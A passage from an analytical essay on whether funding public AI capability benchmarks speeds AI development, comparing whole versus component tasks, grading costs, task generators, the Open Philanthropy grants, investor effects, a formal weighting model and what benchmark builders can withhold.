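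He also considers the possibility that developers neglected environments until recently. Even then, he expects the extra effort to come out of other work that was almost as useful, so total progress would rise by less than the gain from environments alone. He would change his mind if environments were a far better use of money than anything else, but he sees no good public evidence for that. He also expects AI systems that build environments for other AI systems to help gradually rather than at a sudden threshold.

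He calculates that $1 billion would buy ten million environments at $100 each, a million at $1,000 or 100,000 at $10,000. If developers can buy that many environments without going above the trend, a benchmark with a few hundred tasks won't push them above it.

A benchmark can still have an effect. The trend includes better environments because people keep building them, partly from free benchmarks. If everyone stopped publishing tasks, progress might fall below the trend. Greenblatt's argument is about what to forecast, while a funder wants to know what would happen without its grant. His point about shifting effort still helps answer that question. A developer that gets free tasks can spend the savings on the next most useful thing, so the benefit is roughly what the savings achieve there.

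### Twenty whole tasks and 800 component tasks

Suppose a funder is choosing between four benchmarks. Two have 20 whole tasks each, about the number Open Philanthropy was willing to accept, and two have 800 component tasks each. One of each kind has an automatic grader, and people grade the others. The table uses the usual price of $200 to $2,000 for every task and assumes a person charges $200 to grade one attempt, whatever the task's size.

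| Benchmark | Tasks | Replacement cost | Human grading of 64 attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks, automatic grader | 20 | $4,000–40,000 | None |
| Whole tasks, human graders | 20 | $4,000–40,000 | $256,000 |
| Component skills, automatic grader | 800 | $160,000–1.6 million | None |
| Component skills, human graders | 800 | $160,000–1.6 million | $10.24 million |

The component tasks cost 40 times as much to replace only because there are 40 times as many of them. If each benchmark had 800 tasks, the replacement costs would be the same. This supports the argument that a benchmark is safe because it covers little of its field, but not the argument that large tasks are safe.

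The grader decides whether a developer would use the free tasks at all. To train on the 20 human-graded tasks, it would have to pay $256,000 for grading, when it could buy 20 automatically graded ones for $40,000 or less. It would buy them, and the free benchmark would save it nothing. More generally, if p is the price of an equivalent task with an automatic grader, a the number of attempts and g the cost of grading one attempt, a free human-graded task saves

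p − a × g

when that is positive, and otherwise nothing. With 64 attempts, grading has to cost less than about $31 per attempt to beat a $2,000 task, and about $3 to beat a $200 one.

The assumed grading cost of $200 per attempt therefore matters a lot. In the Remote Labor Index, three evaluators each need 11.4 minutes on average. At $50 an hour, grading would cost $28.50 per attempt, or $1,824 per task for 64 attempts, so a developer whose only alternative was a $2,000 task would slightly prefer the free benchmark task. With eight attempts per task, as in Mehta and colleagues' run, grading would cost $1,600 per task even at $200 per attempt. GDPval's experts take more than an hour per comparison, so at $100 an hour, grading 64 attempts would cost at least $6,400 per task.

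Component tasks may be quicker to grade. If judging a translated paragraph costs $5, grading 64 attempts at each task in the 800-task benchmark costs $256,000, the same as grading 64 attempts at each of 20 whole tasks at $200 per attempt. A reliable model judge would remove most of the cost in both cases. At the earlier estimate of 4.5 cents per attempt for a strong judge, grading the whole-task attempts would cost about $58. The judge would have to read more than 10,000 tokens for most large projects, but even at a hundred times the price, the grading would cost less than $6,000.

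Size has its own effect because it changes the price of a task. A whole task usually takes longer to write, solve and check, so using the same price range for both kinds favors the view that whole tasks are safe. The next table uses different prices and numbers.

| Assumption | Whole tasks | Component tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 whole and 800 component tasks at $200–2,000 each | $4,000–40,000 | $160,000–1.6 million |
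| Those prices were for exclusive deals, and shared tasks cost a quarter to a fifth as much | $800–10,000 | $32,000–400,000 |
| A whole task costs $20,000 and a component task $200 | $400,000 | $160,000 |
| The whole tasks also need a $300,000 copy of an office application | $304,000–340,000 | $160,000–1.6 million |
| 800 tasks of each kind at $200–2,000 each | $160,000–1.6 million | $160,000–1.6 million |

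Replacing the 20 whole tasks costs more than replacing the 800 component tasks if each whole task costs more than 40 times as much as a component task. At the same price, a developer would prefer the smaller benchmark if its model learned more from one whole task than from 40 component tasks. If the results of He and colleagues carry over to real work, training on whole tasks also improves component skills, but training on component tasks often doesn't improve performance on whole tasks.

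These sums are small for a developer that spends $1 billion a year on tasks. Suppose, generously, that all of its progress came from those tasks and that every dollar helped equally. Another $1.6 million worth of tasks would then save the developer about 14 hours a year, and another $40,000 worth would save about 20 minutes. If it spent $150 million, which is roughly what Wing's estimate could imply for Anthropic, the savings would be about four days and just over two hours. Diminishing returns would make all of these savings smaller. However, a published benchmark is available to every developer, so ten developers might each save the same amount of time.

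### What replacement cost leaves out

The calculation assumes that anyone can buy another 800 tasks at the going price. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that experts are fairly easy to find but quality control is hard to scale, and one founder said this limited how much the company could sell. A developer may therefore wait months for new tasks when it could download a published benchmark today. It also has to check the quality of the tasks it buys. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese developers buy the same environments as American ones partly because they know those products work. A benchmark that many groups have tested and corrected provides the same assurance for free.

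ChinaTalk reports that environments lose value as models improve. Halluminate's chief executive, Jerry Wu, told Shao that his company has to double the complexity of its environments every six to eight months to keep them useful for the strongest models. At that rate, an environment would have to be eight to sixteen times as complex after two years. A benchmark of easy component tasks is therefore most valuable to leading developers on the day it comes out, while one with very long tasks may not become useful until models sometimes succeed at them.

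The table's most important omission is the value of a method that others can copy. SWE-bench's tasks are less valuable than its method of turning a software project's history into tasks, which grades solutions with the tests that the human fix made pass. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, and SWE-rebench's pipeline used the same approach to produce more than 40 times as many. At $200 each, those problems would cost about $4.3 million. If a benchmark of 20 consulting projects introduced an equally cheap and reliable way to grade management consulting, it could be worth far more to developers than the $40,000 in the table, because they could grade thousands of their own projects without using the original 20.

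Whole tasks probably pose the greater risk here. Good automatic graders already exist for many component skills, so another one adds little, but few exist for large, messy jobs. Whole tasks also need realistic settings, and Barber and Denain note that a single simulated application can support hundreds of tasks. If a benchmark publishes 20 tasks inside a convincing simulated office, developers could reuse the office to build more.

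Counting tasks is meaningless when a program can generate them. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-smith, which creates tasks by breaking working software. A language model introduces subtle errors, a program removes loops or swaps the branches of a condition, a model reverses real past fixes, and the system combines bugs into harder, multi-file tasks. SWE-smith keeps a bug only if it makes at least one existing test fail. At $200 per task, the total would depend only on how many tasks the user chose to generate, so the cost of writing the generator is a better measure.

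Generators also lower the cost of replacing other benchmarks. A developer can generate 800 sorting problems or sudokus almost for free, so it wouldn't pay $160,000 for them. Generators work best for tasks with a simple structure, which are often component skills, and this is another reason the 800-task benchmark is less valuable than the table suggests. If a benchmark includes a generator, the number of published tasks is irrelevant, and its value depends mostly on whether others already have a similar generator.

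A university group with $50,000 can't buy 800 tasks at the going price of $200 each, so a free benchmark lets it do work it would otherwise have to give up. Kovrigin and colleagues trained on EnvBench with a model small enough for a home computer, and Dataconomy describes Prime Intellect's free collection of environments as aimed at smaller developers. Such groups are unlikely to build the most capable models, but they publish their training methods, which large developers can use. This benefit is in addition to what large developers save on buying tasks.

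### The benchmarks that Open Philanthropy paid for

Two early grants from Open Philanthropy's 2023 round drew criticism. One gave Carnegie Mellon University $547,452 for a benchmark, led by Graham Neubig, of web-based tasks from the work of software engineers, managers and accountants. The other gave Princeton University $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan.

In 2024 a critic objected that both professors also build agents. Narasimhan described his goal as developing autonomous agents that learn from experience. Neubig had co-founded All Hands AI, which was developing OpenDevin, a free software engineering agent. At the webinar that introduced the round, Max Nadeau of the foundation had already said that grantees would often have to build a capable agent to show what existing models could do, but that most of the effort should go into measurement.

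One commenter replied that a funder can reasonably pay for the good part of a researcher's work even if another part does harm. The money might indirectly support the rest, but it is easier to check whether someone has delivered a good benchmark than to check most other research. He thought benchmarks might speed up research by giving people a target, but he expected similar benchmarks to do that anyway, whereas the public would gain something it wouldn't otherwise have. He was still mildly sceptical of the grants because he suspected most such projects turn out disappointing.

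His argument is consistent because a substitute that helps developers need not help the public. Kourabi and Patel report that most sellers keep their environments closed and serve developers under exclusive contracts, so developers have many substitutes for a public benchmark, and outsiders never see them. But this addresses only the worry that developers will train on the tasks. A grant that helped someone build a better agent could speed up capabilities even if nobody trained on the benchmark.

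The Carnegie Mellon work became TheAgentCompany, which tests agents inside a simulated software company. Turing's pillow manufacturer and the enterprise environments in Scale's catalogue use a similar idea. The resemblance doesn't show that Turing or Scale copied the benchmark, because anyone training agents to do office work needs a simulated workplace. Developers also don't have to disclose that they trained on TheAgentCompany, so a lack of disclosed training runs doesn't show that nobody used it.

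SWE-bench, which the Princeton group published in October 2023, is a clearer precedent. It came out shortly before the funding round opened, so the grant was not responsible for it. Developers have since trained on thousands of tasks in the same format, and Mehta and colleagues' training run raised scores without using any benchmark's own tasks. If the newer Princeton benchmark had a similar effect, most of it would come from new tasks built in the benchmark's format.

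The size of the grants limits the direct subsidy. If Carnegie Mellon had spent its whole grant on training tasks at $200 to $2,000 each, it could have bought about 270 to 2,700 of them. At those prices, all $25 million that the foundation had committed by July 2024 would have bought 12,500 to 125,000. That sum is 2.5% of the $1 billion that Anthropic alone reportedly discussed spending in a year. The limit applies only to the tasks, though, and a grading method that others copied could be worth many times the grant that paid for it.

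## Effects that need no training, and what a funder can still choose

A benchmark can speed up AI development even if nobody trains on it. Failed attempts show developers what their models can't do, and scores help them choose between competing designs. Published results can also attract investors and lead rival companies to compete for higher scores. These effects don't depend on grading and task size in the way training does.

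### Weaknesses, designs, investors and rivals

A developer needs only one or a few attempts at each task to find a weakness, so it can use human graders. In the Remote Labor Index, three evaluators spending 11.4 minutes each per attempt would need a combined 137 hours or so to judge one attempt at all 240 projects. Judging 64 attempts at each project, as training might require, would take almost 8,800 hours.

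Task size affects what the developer learns from a failure. If a model scores low on a test of writing phishing emails, the developer knows which skill needs work. If it fails at a whole phishing attack, someone has to read the attempt to find out what went wrong, as Mehta and colleagues did with DeepSWE. But testing the whole task also shows which weaknesses matter, since a model might write clumsy emails and still get the password.

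Comparing designs takes many more evaluations, so automatic grading matters more here. Testing 100 versions of a training method on the Remote Labor Index would take nearly seven working years of human judgment. A comparison also needs enough tasks. If two versions each have a 50% chance of passing any task, luck alone can easily put their scores 31 percentage points apart on a 20-task benchmark, but only about 5 points apart on an 800-task one. Better statistics can help developers as well as the public. *AI Cartography* (2026) presents methods for separating real differences in benchmark scores from noise, and its impact statement lists "more targeted optimization" as a possible harm.

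Investors don't need access to the grader, but they need a score they can interpret. As *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* explains, most scores have no natural unit, so the slope of their trend means little. A rise from 40% to 60% on a set of puzzles could be a large advance or a small one. Whole tasks have an advantage because their scores can use units people already understand, such as dollars earned or hours of work.

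METR's time-horizon chart measures task length in hours. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, describes Wall Street investors studying the chart closely and links hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres and chips to hopes that it will keep rising. The article doesn't show how much companies would have spent without the chart, and they had paying customers to serve anyway. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) also suspects that the chart influenced significant investment, but relies on anecdotes.

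OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the best time horizon, according to The Star. But a contest doesn't require whole tasks. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) mentions reports of companies spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power for top scores on benchmarks such as ARC-AGI, which began as a set of small abstract puzzles. A contest doesn't require automatic grading either, although quick scoring makes it easier to run.

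In *Measuring is not enough anymore*, a contributor to METR's task suite compares the time-horizon chart to Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chip makers treated that prediction as a pace they had to match, which helped it come true. The contributor thinks time-horizon research likewise predicts and causes progress, and that on balance it probably increases existential risk. The argument doesn't depend on any developer training on METR's tasks.

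The comparison is weak in one respect, because chip makers could plan a factory around a target density, but nobody knows how to train a model to a chosen time horizon, such as 16 hours. If the chart set the pace of progress, companies' internal plans would probably include target horizons, and business customers would choose models by them.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) partly tests whether developers work toward particular benchmarks. It compares nine benchmarks on which leading developers had published scores with ten on which they hadn't, and finds no statistically significant evidence that models looked more capable on the first group. With so few benchmarks, the test could easily miss a modest effect. Developers may also prepare for benchmarks without publishing their scores. And if competition pushed companies to improve their models generally, scores would rise in both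 groups and the test would show no difference between them.

### Whom capability benchmarks help

Charlie Steiner, who works on AI alignment, asked on a forum whom capability benchmarks are supposed to help. He understood why someone building an AI to do machine-learning research would want to know where it could improve, but not how the same information would help legislators, or police deciding when to cut the power to a data centre. Someone replied that regulation needs thresholds. A politician who expects little from AI may still accept a rule that takes effect only if models reach a certain score.

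Others replied that developers already have internal tests and aren't short of benchmarks, so another public one mostly helps everyone else. This answers the concern about finding weaknesses and comparing designs well, because developers can do both in private. It doesn't answer the concern about investors and rivals, because developers can't use an internal test to win a public contest or impress outsiders who never see it. Publication produces those effects as well as the benefits to the public.

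Michael Dickens names much the same two mechanisms as Cotra in his reply to *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* (Guthmann, 2026), a forum post that asks whether benchmarks do more good than harm in expectation. He says that benchmarks make the growth in capabilities more apparent, which encourages investment, and that they help companies learn how to build more powerful systems. He considers the resulting acceleration of AI capabilities by far the biggest drawback of benchmarks.

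Dickens also doubts the main benefit, because he thinks people with real power ignore warnings from benchmarks. He points out that Anthropic and OpenAI released models that might have crossed danger thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nick Laing, another commenter, guesses that benchmarks do more harm than good. He thinks only an obvious jump in capabilities, or an accident that affected the general public, would alarm people.

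Dickens's position requires scores to influence investors but not governments. That is plausible, because an investor can profit by acting alone, whereas a government has to get many people to agree. But some of the benefits Guthmann lists, such as better forecasts and knowing which defensive technologies to build, don't require politicians to pay attention to scores. Guthmann is also unsure whether scores raise or lower investment, since disappointing ones can deflate hype. The first Remote Labor Index results, for example, were disappointing, with the best agent succeeding on only 2.5% of projects.

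A benchmark that covers only a small part of a domain can measure models well in that domain but train them poorly. A random sample of 100 tasks estimates a model's pass rate to within about 10 percentage points, whether the domain contains ten thousand tasks or a million. Training needs much more variety, as Zeng and colleagues found with their small exercises. However, a developer that sees the sample can commission thousands of similar tasks.

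BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, proposes creating benchmarks for developers to train on. These would measure skills that could make AI safer, such as examining how a model works internally, defending computer networks, speeding up vaccine development and checking facts, and training on them could improve those skills. To find tasks, BlueDot suggests asking safety researchers to record every time an AI tool fails them. It estimates that two people could produce a first batch in a month of hard work, and that a developer might pay for a set of about 100 problems.

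BlueDot warns against general capabilities "dressed up in safety language". For example, it counts programming in Python as a general capability, but treats skill with TransformerLens, a software library for studying language models' inner workings, as specific to safety. This distinction weakens if practice with TransformerLens also makes a model a better programmer, because the benchmark then speeds up the general capability too. Network defence has a further problem, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding it to break in. The proposal is strongest where developers would otherwise have few good tasks.

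### Haupt and colleagues' model

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study how a laboratory responds to a benchmark's scoring. A designer decides how much each task or question counts toward the total score. The laboratory then decides how much effort to put into raising its score, knowing that effort is costly and the result uncertain. The model adapts an economic theory of how to reward a worker who has several duties.

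With one item, the best weight depends on four numbers:

- w is the value to society of better performance on the item.
- x is improvability, which is high if effort is cheap and productive.
- s is the variance of the result, or how much luck affects it.
- r is the laboratory's aversion to risk.

If the item has weight v, the laboratory puts in enough effort to raise performance by xv. Society gains wxv from this, the effort costs ½xv², and the uncertainty costs the laboratory the equivalent of ½rsv². The net benefit is

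wxv − ½xv² − ½rsv²

and it is greatest when the weight is

v* = xw / (x + rs)

If luck plays no part, or the laboratory doesn't mind risk, the best weight is w. Otherwise it is lower, especially if the item is noisy or hard to improve. The table gives invented examples with r = 1.

| Item | w | x | s | Best weight v* | Change in performance xv* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to improve, little noise | 10 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 32 |
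| Hard to improve, little noise | 10 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Easy to improve, much noise | 10 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Same as the first, but progress also creates a risk that costs society 12 | −2 | 4 | 1 | −1.6 | −6.4 |

The designer in this model wants the laboratory to respond, so an item that is easy to improve gets more weight. A funder worried about capabilities externalities has to include them in w. In the last row, the harm from progress exceeds the benefit, so the best weight is negative. A negative weight rewards low scores, as when people praise a developer because its model does badly on a test of bioweapons knowledge. If the designer overlooked the risk and kept the weight at 8, performance would rise by 32 and society would lose 64, even before counting the cost of the effort, and the loss would be larger if the item were easier to improve.

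With several items, the formula becomes v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw. The matrix M represents transfer, meaning how much the same effort improves several items at once, and Σ represents the noise.

Haupt and colleagues estimated improvability on OLMES, a collection of multiple-choice questions. They compared versions of a 4-billion-parameter model that differed in one kind of training at a time (pretraining, supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, or reinforcement learning). They used these comparisons to estimate how much each kind of training raised the chance of a right answer, then divided its price by that gain. Supervised fine-tuning was the cheapest way to improve 50.3% of the questions, reinforcement learning 35.4% and pretraining 14.3%. Questions cheapest to improve by pretraining cost a median of 29 times as much to improve as those cheapest to improve by fine-tuning.

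Reinforcement learning is therefore not the only way to improve on a benchmark. But these were short questions with known answers, and the model was small and fine-tuned only on maths problems. The estimates for individual questions are also very uncertain. They can't show which kind of training would be cheapest for an eleven-hour freelance project.

The model also leaves out much of what a funder worries about. Haupt and colleagues estimated w from a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they would like AI to take over or help with, and they say this omits harms to safety. The model also doesn't include outside investors, the cost of grading or decisions about what to publish.

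An extension covers rivalry between two laboratories competing for a prize. The formula keeps its form, but a constant that depends on the contest replaces r. If the prize is large compared with the value of the items, this constant is negative, so both laboratories put in more effort than the designer would choose. The loser's effort is wasted because only the winner's model is used.

### What a builder can withhold

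A benchmark's builder can publish some parts and keep others back. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) suggests causal studies of how different patterns of exposure affect benchmarks, which would help builders decide what to publish. Without such studies, builders mostly have to reason from how training works.

Withholding the grader leaves developers with the tasks but no ready-made reward, so they would have to write their own tests or rely on a model judge. The drawback for measurement is that outsiders can't check the scoring. OpenAI's engineers found the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified by reading them, and the same faults in a secret grader could have gone unnoticed for years.

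The builder can instead run the grader as a service and limit how often developers use it. A fair score on 100 tasks takes as few as 100 graded attempts, while one pass of training with 64 attempts per task takes 6,400. A limit of a few submissions a month would allow measurement but make training impractical. Independent auditors could still inspect the tests under a confidentiality agreement.

Withholding the tasks themselves, along with any simulated office or other setting that developers could reuse, removes more training value. But even a description of the tasks can help developers train for them. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had published a description of every task in HCAST, one of the collections it uses to measure time horizons. Many of the tasks that take a person between 1.5 and 3.5 hours are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning work. A developer that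 knows this can generate similar tasks or pay a data company to write them. The post doesn't accuse any developer of doing so to improve its time horizon.

Secret tasks also require trust. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts how OpenAI paid to have FrontierMath created, then advertised its o3 model partly on the model's FrontierMath score. OpenAI and the benchmark's makers had agreed to keep their partnership quiet until o3's release, and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems. Outsiders had no way to check whether it did.

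Hidden tasks can make scores less informative if they differ from the published ones. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which language models played AI developers, funders and a regulator. They compared public benchmarks with private ones whose tasks rewarded a slightly different mix of skills. Making the benchmarks private narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks but widened it on the other three. In the clinical reasoning benchmark, for example, the private version gave more credit for general reasoning, where models were strong, and less for medical knowledge, so scores rose without users being any better off.

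This pattern disappeared when the private tasks rewarded the same mix of skills as the public ones. A builder should therefore draw both sets from the same pool. Dave and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis because they invented the market and its users' needs and didn't model developers' internal tests.

Publishing fewer tasks lowers the cost of replacing them proportionally. Going from 800 tasks to 20 would cut that cost by about 97%, but it would increase the margin of error on a score of 50% from about 3.5 percentage points to 22. Developers could also still copy the format. A better compromise might be to publish 20 examples and keep the other 780 private for official scoring, which would preserve the precision and show outsiders the kind of task involved.

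A builder can record partial credit on each task but publish only the average. The average is all the public needs for early warning, because the scale remains continuous. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and developers can't tell from the average which attempts did better. The drawback is that outside researchers lose the chance to study where models get stuck.

Reference solutions are among the easiest things to withhold. Developers can use them to train a model by imitation, to start a model partway through a task, or to make a judge more reliable, as Gunjal and colleagues found. Official evaluators can still use withheld solutions in private. The main drawback of withholding them is that outsiders can't confirm that each task has a solution, though the builder can let a few outsiders check.

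Delaying publication works best for tasks that current models can already do some of the time. At the pace Halluminate's chief executive described, a year's delay would leave such tasks well behind what leading developers need. For very long tasks that no model can do today, a year's delay may instead help developers, because it could release the tasks just as models begin to succeed often enough to learn from them. Delay also prevents outsiders from checking the scores until people have already acted on them.

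These measures do little about investors or rivalry, which depend on the published scores. A builder can leave out a ranking or report results less often, but the public also learns less from occasional results.

### Whole tasks as better measurements

A funder can prefer whole tasks for their construct validity, even if developers can train on them. The slides in *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs* set the standard that everyone should agree a high score implies a real-world capability. Tests of component skills often fall short of this. For example, Motwani and colleagues' model solved only about half as many two-question chains as its accuracy on single questions implied.

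A whole task isn't automatically a valid test, though. In a note on the limitations of its time horizons, METR (2026) explains that developers already train heavily on automatically graded tasks. To avoid overestimating what models can do in real work, an automatically graded benchmark would need more realistic tasks than the ones developers train on, which is hard to achieve. METR also notes that its tasks are better defined than much real work and require less knowledge of a particular project.

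An employer who read METR's chart of progress on software tasks as a forecast of productivity in 2025 would have been badly wrong. While the chart showed rapid progress that year, METR ran a randomised trial in which developers using AI tools took 19% longer, although they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The Star reports that a follow-up in early 2026 estimated a speedup of about 20%. The 2025 trial doesn't contradict the chart, because the trial measured AI helping people and the chart measures AI working alone.

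Construct validity is therefore a reason to prefer whole tasks graded by people, at least where grading programs miss much of what matters. These tasks are also harder to train on, though this is because people grade them, and it will last only until model judges improve. Human grading is affordable for measurement. At the Remote Labor Index's grading pace and $50 an hour, grading 20 projects from each of 50 models would cost about $28,500 a year, less than a tenth of the smallest grant in Open Philanthropy's 2023 round.

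A more valid benchmark may attract more investment, because investors, as much as the public, want to know what models can do in real work. A funder who chooses whole tasks for their validity has to accept this effect or judge that better public understanding is worth it.

In some fields, testers can't responsibly use whole tasks. They can't ask a model to help make a real biological weapon and see whether it works, so they have to test component skills, such as answering questions about laboratory methods. Withholding matters more for these tests, because training on them could improve skills that people want to keep out of AI models.
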